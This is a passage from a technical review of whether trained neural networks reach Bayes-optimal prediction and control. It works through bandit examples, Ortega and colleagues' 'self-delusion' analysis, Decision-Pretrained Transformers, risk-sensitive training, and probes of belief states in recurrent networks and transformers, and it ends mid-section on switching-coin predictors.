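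where $P(o\mid b,a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)P(o\mid\theta,a)$ is the forecast of the response and $b_{ao}(\theta)\propto b(\theta)P(o\mid\theta,a)$ is the belief after seeing it. In a maze, the value would also depend on the agent's position.

Information enters the equation through $b_{ao}$. An action with a low immediate reward can still be the best choice if its outcome leads to better decisions later. The equation therefore measures the value of information in the same units as reward. Information gained without giving up reward can't lower an optimal agent's expected return, because the agent could ignore it.

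### A bandit with two pulls

Suppose an agent gets two pulls in each task and can choose a safe or a risky lever each time. The safe lever gives an average reward of 0.55 in every task. The risky lever gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its success rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each task. Its expected reward, by Laplace's rule, is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure.

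An agent that considers only the next reward pulls the safe lever twice and earns 1.100. An agent that tries the risky lever first expects 0.500 from that pull. If it succeeds, the agent pulls it again for an expected 0.667, and if it fails, the agent switches to the safe lever for 0.55. The total is

$$0.500+\tfrac12(0.667)+\tfrac12(0.550)=1.108.$$

Exploring first is therefore Bayes-optimal. It costs 0.050 on the first pull and gains 0.058 on the second.

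A Thompson sampler begins by drawing a success rate from the uniform distribution and pulls the risky lever if that rate exceeds 0.55, which happens 45% of the time. It pulls the risky lever again with a probability of about 70% after a success and about 20% after a failure. Averaging over these cases gives the bottom row of the table.

| Strategy | First pull | Second pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
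| Always safe | 0.550 | 0.550 | 1.100 |
| Explore first (Bayes-optimal) | 0.500 | 0.608 | 1.108 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.528 | 0.546 | 1.074 |

Here Thompson sampling earns less than never exploring. More than half the time it starts with the safe lever and learns nothing. On the last pull, when information is no longer useful, it still chooses at random between the levers. All three strategies earn well below the roughly 1.30 that an agent would earn if it knew the risky lever's success rate.

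The advantage of exploring depends on the number of pulls. With two pulls, exploring is better only if the safe lever's average is below 5/9 (about 0.556). With three pulls and the same safe lever, the Bayes-optimal policy earns 1.725, compared with 1.650 for always pulling the safe lever. Thompson sampling also does better in longer runs, where its early randomness matters less and the posterior concentrates on the true task.

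### Why the policy must improve during training

A Monte-Carlo average is enough for prediction, but in the case of acting it estimates the return of the policy that produced the data, which is poor early in training. Ortega and colleagues therefore average over tasks and gradually improve the policy at the same time.

In their version, the network outputs an estimated return for each action. The training program adjusts the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the network's estimate for the next action. At first the network chooses actions at random. The program then slowly makes it favour actions with higher estimates, until it nearly always takes the one with the highest. Ortega and colleagues note that practitioners usually find a good schedule for this shift by trial and error.

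The two-pull bandit shows why the schedule matters. While the second pull is still random, starting with the risky lever earns 1.025 on average and starting with the safe lever earns 1.075, so the estimates favour the safe lever. Exploring becomes the better choice only after the network has learned to respond to the first outcome, when the risky start earns 1.108 and the safe start earns 1.100. If the program had made the network commit to the safe lever before then, the network would have stopped collecting the data that could correct the mistake.

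A network can get stuck on a policy that always plays safe. If it changes only its first pull and still plays safe afterwards, its return falls to 1.050. Changing only its response to a success on the risky lever doesn't affect the return, because that success never occurs. The network has to make both changes to reach 1.108.

Convergence is therefore a stronger assumption for Bayes-optimal control than for prediction. The estimates have to be accurate, the policy has to become optimal, and the network has to keep visiting the relevant histories during training. Imitation is easier because the expert determines the correct output after each history, and the imitator's policy affects only how often each history appears in training.

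### Why past actions are not evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why a network trained on recordings of experts can predict their next actions well and yet, in general, fail when it acts by following its own predictions.

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a predictor trained on recordings of the expert should assign probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box the expert opens. When the network chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is and picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, although the true probability is 1/2. The paper calls this a *self-delusion*.

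The cause is the hidden task, which influenced the expert's action but can't influence the network's. In the language of causal inference, the network's action is an *intervention*, written $\text{do}(a)$, because something other than the usual cause sets its value. After one action and one response, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid \text{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

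The formula on the left includes a factor that counts the action as evidence, which is right when an informed expert chose the action. If the agent chose it, that factor should be left out, as in the formula on the right.

The mistake can outweigh the evidence from rewards. Ortega and colleagues modelled a bandit with five levers, where the best lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their noisy expert picks the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the agent pulls a lever and gets no reward, the probability that this lever is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the agent counts its own pull as an expert's choice, the probability rises to 33% instead. Counting the pull this way multiplies the odds of that lever over any other by six, while the missing reward divides them only by three, so every failure makes the agent more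 confident in the lever.

Each version ran three times for 20 rounds. When past actions counted as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong lever. In one, the agent pulled the same bad lever 19 times and collected five rewards. When past actions counted as interventions, all three runs tried several levers and ended mostly on the best one. Three runs only illustrate the pattern, which the calculation above explains.

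The remedy is to train on the network's own actions while an expert reveals what the expert would have done, which the paper calls *counterfactual teaching*. The 2019 construction of a Thompson sampler already works this way. The network's action probabilities cancel from the posterior, so the training data produce the formula on the right without anyone programming it. Training to maximise return also avoids the problem, provided the network generates its own training runs.

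Recordings alone don't offer this protection. If the network picks a different action from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the network's action doesn't help, because it may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues stress that collecting more recordings can't solve the problem. Solving it requires assumptions about the hidden causes of the expert's choices, and in 2021 they said it was still an open question how to build these into meta-learning.

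A similar error affects methods that use a sequence model to predict the actions that typically precede a high return. The agent chooses the target return itself, so conditioning on it introduces false evidence that the task is one where high returns are likely. The paper extends the analysis to language models because their own earlier words become part of their input. In all these cases, the error is small if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and it disappears if they reveal all of it.

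### Transformers that imitate posterior sampling

Imitation can work with stored data if the data are labelled with the best actions. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train a transformer to predict the best action in a given state from that state and a dataset of interactions with a hidden task. They call it a *Decision-Pretrained Transformer*, or DPT. In a new task, it starts with an empty dataset, samples an action from its predicted distribution, adds the result to the dataset and repeats.

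They prove that this procedure produces the same distribution of behaviour as *posterior sampling*, the extension of Thompson sampling to environments with states. The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly, and that the actions in each dataset depend only on the history observed so far, not on hidden knowledge of the task. The second assumption makes the action probabilities cancel from the posterior, as they did above. It doesn't apply to the label, which can come from someone who knows the task.

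For environments with states, the theorem requires a change to the training. A Thompson sampler that draws a new task at every step can keep switching plans, heading for one exit of a maze and then for another. The 2019 report suggested updating the posterior only at the end of an episode. Lee and colleagues do this by also giving the network the states visited and actions taken so far in the current episode, as if an expert had chosen those actions. This deliberate self-delusion keeps the network acting on one guess until the episode ends, when the program clears this record and the network updates on what actually happened. Their experiments with states used the simpler training, which only approximates posterior sampling.

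On new bandits with five levers, the DPT's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and another standard exploration algorithm, although its training objective had no term for exploration. Lee and colleagues also trained it on bandits whose average payoffs were a linear function of hidden features of the levers, using datasets collected by a Thompson sampler that didn't use this structure. The DPT clearly outperformed that sampler and nearly matched an algorithm that was given the features in advance. This is what one would expect from a posterior based on the true task distribution, which includes the linear structure even if the algorithm that collected the data doesn't use it.

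Adding expert choices to the training datasets made the network more cautious about levers with little data, and it did better than the standard DPT on new datasets that also contained expert choices. The actions in those datasets were evidence because someone who knew the answer had selected them. If such a network collected its own data, treating its own actions as evidence in the same way would be a self-delusion.

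They also tested the DPT in a dark room of 10 by 10 squares, where the agent has to find an invisible goal. After a few episodes in rooms with new goals, it reached a higher final return than RL², the recurrent method from the first section that trains directly for return. In theory, a return-maximising network can't do worse on average than a posterior sampler with the same tasks, information and number of steps. This comparison didn't meet those conditions, since the goals were new and RL² had trained to adapt within four episodes while the DPT had up to 40. Still, the result fits the concern that return is the better objective but harder to optimise. The DPT avoids much of that difficulty, but it needs the best actions as training labels. Labels from agents that had each trained on a single task worked almost as well as optimal ones.

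Later work builds on this result. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the DPT as one case in a general theory of transformers that learn from an expert algorithm, and *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) focuses on how DPTs explore in bandits. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a trained network as implicitly forming a posterior, sampling a task and following that task's best policy. The theorem describes only the network's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the network carries out these steps internally. It also doesn't show how closely real networks satisfy its assumptions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines this practical question, whereas earlier work analysed exact posterior sampling.

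### Why Bayes-optimal agents ignore risk and ambiguity

The value equation explains the neutrality to risk and ambiguity mentioned earlier. It depends only on the average reward, so the spread of possible payoffs doesn't affect the agent's choice.

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In the value equation, the forecast $P(o\mid b,a)$ combines the agent's uncertainty about the task with the randomness within each task. Suppose one urn holds five winning and five losing marbles, and another holds an unknown mixture that the agent's prior treats as equally likely to favour winning or losing. Both give a 50% chance of winning a single draw, so a Bayes-optimal agent has no preference between them. If it can draw repeatedly, it may prefer the unknown urn, because it can learn whether that urn holds mostly winning marbles. In the two-pull bandit, for example, the agent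 accepts a lower expected first reward to try the unknown lever.

People often avoid betting on an urn when they don't know its mix of colors, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* explains why a pessimistic prior doesn't account for this. Suppose someone avoids the unknown urn because she expects it to contain mostly red marbles, which lose. If the rules change so that red marbles win and green ones lose, she should switch to the unknown urn. In Ellsberg's thought experiments, people still avoid it. One way to model their choices is to keep several priors and judge each option by the prior that makes it look worst. An agent that does this is not Bayes-optimal for any single prior.

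### Training agents to be cautious

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* changes attitudes to risk by changing the training environment. Let $T(o\mid a)$ be the normal probability of outcome $o$, and $\hat V(o)$ the agent's current estimate of its value. The modified environment uses

$$\rho(o\mid a)=\frac{T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta \hat V(o)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative $\beta$ makes outcomes that the agent values less likely, and a positive $\beta$ makes them more likely. For small $\beta$, the value of an action becomes approximately its normal expected value plus $\beta$ times the variance.

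With $\beta=-1$, for example, a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 1 becomes one with an 88% chance of losing, and its average return falls from 0 to about −0.76. (The approximation would give −1, which is inaccurate because this $\beta$ isn't small.) The network still learns by maximising average return, but in an environment where gambles tend to go badly. It then stays cautious when the normal probabilities are restored.

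In the experiments, agents chose between a safe urn with a guaranteed payoff of 0 and a risky urn of ten marbles, each worth 1, 0 or −1. For each setting of $\beta$, the experimenters trained five agents and tested them on all 66 possible contents of the risky urn. With $\beta=-1$, agents that could see the contents mostly chose the safe urn, and they took more risks as $\beta$ increased. At $\beta=0$ they were nearly, but not exactly, risk-neutral. The paper suggests that noise in training or a known tendency of reinforcement learning to overestimate values may explain the deviation. The pattern was similar when agents had to discover the contents over 20 draws.

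Ambiguity needs a different method, because the agent first has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. The paper trains 20 agents separately on red, white and green marbles. Since they all learn from the same task distribution, they should agree on familiar urns, but nothing in training makes them agree about colours they have never seen. Another network, the *meta-policy*, receives the average and spread of their value estimates and makes the final choice. Its training also includes blue marbles, which are new to the 20 agents. The meta-policy can learn to avoid options on which the agents disagree if blue marbles lose, or to seek out such options if blue marbles win.

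The test used yellow marbles, which none of the networks had encountered. The agents disagreed more when the urn held more yellow marbles. As yellow marbles increased, a meta-policy for which blue marbles had lost in training chose the certain urn more often, and one for which they had won chose it less often. The learned attitude transferred from one new colour to another, but it depended on the designer's choice of blue payoffs and on the 20 agents disagreeing when they met something new, which training encourages only indirectly.

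In a final experiment, the agent moved through a small grid world with 20 marbles and had to walk to each marble to collect it. Over 200 starting layouts, agents with good experiences of novelty collected more of the unfamiliar grey marbles than agents with bad experiences. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer of the green marbles they knew were valuable, because avoiding both red and grey marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

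## Do trained networks match the Bayes-optimal solution, in output and in internal state?

On simple tasks where the Bayes-optimal solution is known, trained recurrent networks produce almost the same outputs as that solution. Their internal states contain the information that the Bayesian solution uses, but usually other information as well.

### What an optimal predictor remembers

A coin predictor needs to store only the counts of heads and tails (see the first section), so its state machine is very compact. Runs of up to 20 flips have about 2.1 million possible histories but only 231 possible pairs of counts.

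Other kinds of data have equally short summaries. Suppose each task draws values from a normal distribution with a hidden mean and a known variance of 1, and the prior for that mean is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor then needs only its estimate of the mean and the precision of that estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance. Each new value moves the estimate towards that value and adds 1 to the precision. For example, after the value 2, the estimate is 1 and the precision is 2. If the next value is 0, the estimate becomes 2/3 and the precision becomes 3. The same two values in the opposite order would give the same result.

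Ortega and colleagues looked for such a machine in their trained coin predictor, the network with 20 memory cells from the first section. They recorded its memory states after different histories and plotted these states along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts. They compared the two by eye, and for only one small network, but the resemblance suggested that the network had learned something like the counting machine.

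### Why a predictor without memory can't keep up

Genewein and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that some form of memory is necessary. They call a model memoryless if it gives a sequence the probability

$$\nu(x_{1:n})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\nu_t(x_t).$$

The forecast $\nu_t$ may differ from step to step, but it can't depend on earlier observations.

The proof is by contradiction and can be illustrated with the two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. As flips accumulate, the Bayesian mixture's forecast approaches the bias of whichever coin is in use. If a memoryless model's forecast converged to the mixture's on both coins, it would have to approach 0.2 on one coin and 0.8 on the other. But at each step the model makes the same forecast for both coins, and that forecast is always at least 0.3 away from one of the two biases. The theorem covers any set of tasks that contains two whose average forecasts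 stay apart.

A larger network doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network computes $\nu_t$. Genewein and colleagues say the same argument applies to models that see only the last $k$ observations, although they expect longer windows to give better approximations. For the two coins, a predictor that sees only the last two flips has an expected loss of at least 0.593 per flip, which is the mixture's loss after two flips. With a window of ten flips, the minimum is about 0.510. The mixture's loss keeps approaching 0.500, the loss of a predictor that knows the coin.

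### Fourteen tasks with known answers

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether networks with enough memory reach the Bayes-optimal solution. They used 14 families of tasks for which that solution can be calculated, and each episode lasted 20 steps.

In ten of the families, the network predicted the next observation. The observations were coin flips, outcomes with three categories, or normally or exponentially distributed values, and the experimenters varied the prior for each type. For instance, one set of coins had uniformly random biases, while most coins in another favoured the same side. The other four families were bandits with two levers. In two of them, each pull either gave a reward or didn't, and in the other two, the size of the reward was normally distributed.

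The networks had an input layer, a layer of LSTM cells (a standard type of recurrent memory) and an output layer. Each layer had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits. Since an LSTM stores two numbers per unit, the memory held 64 or 512 numbers. The experimenters trained ten networks per family from different random starting weights, minimizing log loss for prediction and maximizing return for bandits.

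For the prediction tasks, textbook formulas give the exact posterior predictive. For the bandits, solving the value equation directly would take too much computation, so Mikulik and colleagues used *Gittins indices*. The index of a lever is the guaranteed payoff per pull that would be just as attractive as continuing with that lever, including the value of what the agent could learn from it. The agent pulls the lever with the highest index. (This rule is exactly optimal for independent levers in endless runs with discounted rewards. For 20 pulls it is only a close approximation.)

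### Comparing the outputs

To compare two predictors, Mikulik and colleagues fed both the same observations, calculated the KL divergence between their forecasts at every step, and added up the results:

$$d=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{20}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^{\text{Bayes}}_t\,\|\,\pi^{\text{network}}_t\bigr).$$

They averaged this sum over $K=500$ episodes. The average is a sampled estimate of the network's excess loss, the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. A distance of zero would therefore mean the network had reached the minimum in the proof.

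Forecasts have a single correct answer, but bandits often have several optimal choices. Before the first pull, two levers with the same prior are equally good, so two optimal agents can choose differently. For bandits, the experimenters therefore measured only the difference in average reward. This test is less strict because it misses differences in behaviour that don't affect expected reward, and a lucky choice in one episode can offset a mistake in another.

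By these measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal solutions. In an example episode of the three-category task, the network's forecasts changed almost exactly as the Bayesian ones did with each observation, and both approached the true probabilities. In an example bandit episode, the network's regret grew at essentially the same rate as the index rule's.

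### How training approaches the optimum

The experimenters also saved the networks at regular intervals during training. The networks learned to use the data well at some steps of an episode earlier in training than at others. The average loss halfway through training can therefore combine near-optimal predictions at some steps with poor ones at others.

To compare whole training runs, Mikulik and colleagues measured how much the networks' behaviour differed from one another's and from the Bayes-optimal solution's. They then drew a map on which similar behaviours lie close together. The ten runs took somewhat different routes at first and later converged on the Bayes-optimal point. The researchers conclude that the Bayes-optimal solution is a *fixed point* of training, meaning that further training doesn't move a network away from it.

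For these tasks, there is good evidence that trained networks match the Bayes-optimal solution, although the networks were larger than the solutions required. The sufficient statistics have only two to four dimensions, and in preliminary tests a layer width of three was enough in principle for the prediction tasks. The experimenters chose wider networks because the smallest ones trained more slowly and less steadily, so a network that can represent the solution can still have trouble learning it. The extra capacity made convergence more reliable, but it also allowed the networks to store more information than they needed.

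### Longer episodes and shorter memories

The experimenters trained the networks on 20-step episodes but also ran them for 30 steps. In the example episodes, the networks continued to behave much like the Bayes-optimal solutions during the last ten steps, where a network that had only fitted its outputs to histories of the usual length could have failed. This suggests that the networks had learned an update rule that works for at least ten steps beyond the training length.

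Mikulik and colleagues also trained feedforward networks, which carry no internal state between steps, and gave them only a fixed number of recent observations. With short windows, performance dropped sharply, as expected from the memory theorem. Longer windows helped more in some tasks than in others. In the three-category tasks and the normal-value task with less noise, networks with a window as long as the episode performed almost as well as the LSTM. In other tasks, performance levelled off as the window grew.

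When the window covers the whole episode, the feedforward network has all the data, so the theorem doesn't explain a gap that remains. Either the network can't represent the right function of those data or training doesn't find it. Bayes-optimal prediction requires access to past data, but the network also has to extract the right summary from them.

### Translating states between machines

A network with matching outputs could resemble either the counting machine or the lookup table from the first section. To tell these apart, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the simulation test. Exact simulation would require checking every history and every state, so they used an approximate version:

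1. Both machines receive the same inputs, and the experimenters record their states. For bandits, the trained network chooses the levers and the Bayes-optimal agent receives the same choices and rewards.
2. The experimenters reduce the network's memory to the few directions in which it varies most, using as many directions as the sufficient statistic has numbers.
3. A small translator network learns from 500 episodes to turn one machine's state into the other's. Its squared error on 500 new episodes is the *state error*.
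4. The experimenters put the translated state into the receiving machine and compare its output with that of the original machine. The difference is the *output error*.

The test covers both directions. Translating the network's memory into counts shows whether the Bayes-optimal machine can simulate the network, and the reverse translation shows whether the network can simulate that machine.

The Bayes-optimal machine simulated the trained networks very well. When a network's state was translated into counts or another sufficient statistic, the machine produced nearly the same outputs as the network. In the reverse direction, the state error was also low in almost all tasks, but the output error was often noticeable. In those cases the network didn't accurately simulate the Bayes-optimal machine, even though it behaved like the machine when running on its own.

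### Why the translation often fails in one direction

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep redundant information, such as the order of the flips. If so, several memory states share the same pair of counts, as with the lookup table, and a translator that receives only the counts can't reliably produce the right one.

A translator that minimises squared error will tend towards the average of the possible states. The network may never have been in that average state during training, so its output from there may not be sensible. A small state error can therefore produce a noticeable output error, particularly if the output layer is sensitive to the directions in which these states differ.

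The procedure itself may add to the error. When the experimenters put a translated state into the network, they set only the main two to four directions and fixed the others at their average values. Those other directions accounted for 3% to 12% of the variation in the trained networks' memory. If the output layer uses any of that variation, the implanted state is missing something the output depends on. Redundancy is still a plausible explanation, since training rewards good outputs and doesn't penalize keeping the order of the flips in memory, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the procedure's.

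### Why untrained networks pass part of the test

In the bandit tasks, the state error was often about as low before training as after it. This needs an explanation, because a network with random weights hasn't learned to count wins and losses.

Mikulik and colleagues attribute it to a *reservoir effect*. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every history, so its state preserves the history in scrambled form. Similarly, suppose coin flips are stored as a string of digits, with 1 for heads and 2 for tails, so that heads, tails, heads becomes 121. The string doesn't store the number of heads or tails, but anyone reading it can count them. The translator in the simulation test is flexible enough to do this kind of counting itself.

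So being able to read counts or beliefs from a network's memory shows only that the memory has kept the relevant information, not that training put them there in a usable form. The share of variation in the main directions is no better as evidence, since it was 93% to 98% in the untrained networks and 88% to 97% in the trained ones. The output error is more informative because an untrained network's output layer can't turn the preserved history into good forecasts or choices.

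### Adding a prediction goal

If redundancy arises because nothing discourages it, a different training goal might reduce it. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues tested this in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) by repeating the simulation test on a wider range of decision tasks.

The study compared two types of recurrent network, both with a narrow layer, the *bottleneck*, between the memory and the policy, which chooses actions. The plain version, an RL² agent, learned only from rewards. In the other version, the memory and bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward, with a penalty for changing the bottleneck's contents more than the data required. The policy then learned to choose actions from those contents, but its reward signal wasn't used to train the memory.

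One of the tasks is a classic problem called Tiger. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the treasure's door gives +10. Listening gives −1 and produces a report of the tiger's position that is right 80% of the time. After one report, opening the other door has an expected reward of −12. After two matching reports, the probability that they are right is about 94%, and the expected reward rises to +3.5. The optimal agent only has to track one probability. In a harder variant, the tiger switches doors with a 10% chance at every step, so old reports become less informative.

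The table shows the average state errors for the bottleneck layer, multiplied by 100. "Belief to network" means translating the Bayes-optimal state into the network's state, which redundant information makes difficult. Reports in both Tiger tasks are 80% accurate.

| Task | Belief to network: rewards only | Belief to network: with prediction | Network to belief: rewards only | Network to belief: with prediction |
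|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lever bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Bandit with changing payoffs | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Tiger | 8.0 | 2.9 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Tiger that moves | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 0.08 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

In the bandit with changing payoffs and both Tiger tasks, the Bayesian belief can be read from the plain network's state with very little error, but the state can't be reconstructed nearly as well from the belief. One would expect this if the state encodes the right belief plus other information. In every row of the table, training on prediction reduced the error in reconstructing the state from the belief.

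These differences don't always show up in the rewards. Both versions came close to the optimal return in all of these tasks except the oracle bandit. In that task, one of ten levers pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh lever never pays more than 1, but the exact size of its payoff identifies the lever that pays 5. The best plan over six pulls is to pull the eleventh lever once and then pull the lever it identifies five times. Networks that also learned to predict found this plan, while those trained only on rewards learned to pull the eleventh lever but didn't consistently use the information from its payoff.

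Kuo and colleagues credit most of the improvement to learning to predict. The bottleneck alone doesn't explain it, since both versions had one. The penalty doesn't either, at least in the two-lever bandit, where removing the penalty raised the error in the difficult direction only from 0.8 to 1.0. Letting the reward signal shape the memory as well brought no consistent benefit.

The network's memory, however, is in the recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next and feeds the bottleneck. In that layer, errors in the difficult direction remained large with either type of training. For the two-lever bandit, they were 11.4 when the network was trained on rewards alone and 21.4 when it was also trained to predict. Learning to predict gave the network a compact summary of its belief for the policy to use, but the recurrent layer still wasn't the minimal Bayesian state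 machine.

### Belief states in transformers

A transformer doesn't pass a single compact state from step to step, so it isn't obvious where it would store its equivalent of the counts. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each input position and that every layer adds to.

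Their training sequences came from *hidden Markov models*. Such a model has a hidden state that changes at every step and produces a visible symbol, or *token*, as it does so. The hidden state is like a task parameter that keeps changing. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the model produces token $x$ and moves to state $j$ if it is now in state $i$. An observer who assigns probability $b_i$ to each state should update to

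$$b'_j=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with an allowance for the change of state.

These beliefs contain more information than the forecast of the next observation. For example, suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, where the random digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the observer starts at an unknown point. If the first two digits are 0, 1, the next must be the random one. If they are 1, 0, the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories give a 50% chance that the next digit is 0, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 following 0, 1 and has only a 25% chance of being 0 following 1, 0. A predictor that stored only its current forecast could not distinguish the two histories, so its forecast one step later would be less accurate.

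Shai and colleagues first used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs of a perfect observer of Mess3 form a fractal. They trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers per position in its residual stream to predict the next token in sequences of up to ten tokens. Then they fitted a linear map from these numbers to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the mapped points, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

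The reservoir objection applies less to this evidence than to the state errors in bandits. A linear map can do little computation itself, and the fractal emerged only gradually during training. It also appeared when the experimenters fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs, pairing each with the wrong sequence, the map put every point near the centre of the triangle.

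In Mess3, though, different beliefs lead to different forecasts for the next token. The transformer has to represent the forecast anyway, so the fractal might reflect only the forecast. The second process separates beliefs from forecasts. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where the pattern begins can have 36 different beliefs, and many of them give the same forecast for the next bit.

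Here no single layer, including the final one, contained the full beliefs, but a linear map from all layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token forecasts much less well ($R^2=0.31$). Combining the layers gives the linear map more inputs, which makes it easier to find a good fit by accident. However, the fit improved as the transformer's predictions approached the optimum, which is evidence against an accidental fit.

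The transformer architecture plausibly explains why the belief is spread across layers. The final layer only has to represent the next forecast at its own position. Later positions can attend to earlier layers, so those layers can hold the rest of the belief until a later forecast uses it.

Each of these small transformers learned a single process with at most five hidden states. Shai and colleagues expect similar results when the process varies from one sequence to the next, as in meta-learning, but they didn't test this. For realistic data such as natural language, the belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could store only a compressed version of it.

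### What matching outputs imply about internal states

Matching Bayes-optimal behaviour constrains a network's internal states. Suppose a recurrent coin predictor gives exactly the Bayes-optimal forecast after every history and every possible continuation. If two histories lead to the same memory state, the network must give the same forecasts after any continuation they share. Those forecasts are optimal for both histories, so both must have the same counts of heads and tails. Each memory state therefore corresponds to only one pair of counts, so a mapping from memory states to counts must exist. Shai and colleagues cite the more general result that an optimal recurrent predictor must retain everything about the past that matters for predicting the future.

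This explains why the Bayes-optimal machine could simulate the trained predictors so well. That success follows from matching outputs, so it adds little independent evidence about how the network works. Matching outputs does not guarantee a translation from counts to memory, because several memory states can correspond to the same counts.

The implication is weaker for decisions. In the Tiger task, an agent should listen again whether it thinks the probability that the tiger is behind the left door is 50% or 60%, so its next choice doesn't show which belief it holds. Later choices may depend on the difference, but fewer remain near the end of an episode. Real networks also match the optimum only approximately, so they can merge rare histories that should stay separate, with almost no effect on loss or reward.

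Optimal outputs don't determine how a network encodes the information either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly predicts the process with the three related bits, but doesn't represent the beliefs in a way that a linear map can recover. The optimality proof therefore doesn't predict the linear pattern in trained transformers, which reflects what gradient descent tends to find.

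Whether the network performs anything like a Bayesian update is also a separate question. Shai and colleagues say they showed only that the beliefs are present and didn't test for a mechanism that updates them. One way to look for it would be to replace the part of a network's state that encodes the belief, let the network continue, and check whether its later forecasts change in line with Bayes' rule. The simulation test does part of this by implanting a translated state and comparing the resulting output. Trained recurrent networks often failed that test when the implanted state came from the counts alone, even though their own states produced nearly optimal outputs.

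## Does the match hold where exact Bayesian inference is hard?

The coins and bandits of the last section have optimal solutions that can be described with a few numbers, but most problems don't. Exact Bayesian inference usually means averaging over more explanations than any computer could list, and algorithms can avoid listing them all only in special cases. In the ones researchers have tried, well-trained networks came very close to the exact answer. In other cases the evidence is indirect, because nobody has an exact answer to compare with.

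### Coins whose bias jumps

In their 2023 paper, Genewein and colleagues made coin prediction harder by letting the bias jump at hidden times. Each sequence of 256 flips consists of segments, each with its own bias, and the network receives only the flips. A task is now a list of switching times and biases. Counting all heads and tails no longer works, because flips from before the last switch carry no information about the current bias, and the time of that switch has to be inferred.

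Within a segment, the optimal forecast is close to Laplace's rule. The experimenters drew the biases from a distribution that favours strongly biased coins over nearly fair ones. Under this prior, the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $t$ flips is $(h+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$, known as the *KT estimator* after Krichevsky and Trofimov. A predictor that knew the switching times could apply this formula and reset the counts at each switch. Genewein and colleagues use this predictor as a reference and call it the KT Oracle.

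A Bayesian who doesn't know the switching times has to average over all the ways to cut the sequence into segments. For 256 flips, there are $2^{255}$ ways, or about $6\times10^{76}$. Two known algorithms compute this kind of average exactly, each for a different prior over switching times.

*Partition Tree Weighting* (PTW) restricts where switches can fall. With probability 1/2 there is a switch exactly in the middle of the sequence. If there is, each half has a switch in its own middle with probability 1/2, and so on down to single flips. This still leaves about $10^{45}$ possible partitions, but the two halves are independent once there is a switch between them, so a short recursion covers them all:

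$$\mathrm{PTW}_d(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(x)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{\text{left}})\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{\text{right}}).$$

Here $2^d$ is the length of the sequence, and $\mathrm{KT}(x)$ is the probability that the KT estimator gives to the whole sequence. For the four flips heads, heads, tails, tails, a single segment gives a probability of 3/128, or about 0.023. Each half has probability 5/16, so a switch in the middle gives 25/256, or about 0.098. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so the posterior probability of a switch in the middle is 81%.

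The other algorithm, which Frans Willems published in 1996 and Genewein and colleagues call LIN, allows a switch after any flip. Under its prior, a segment that has lasted $k$ flips ends there with probability $1/(2k)$, so long segments tend to continue. Its predictions depend on earlier switches only through when the current segment began, so it can keep one weight for each possible starting point. Its running time therefore grows with the square of the sequence length instead of exponentially.

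### How close the networks came

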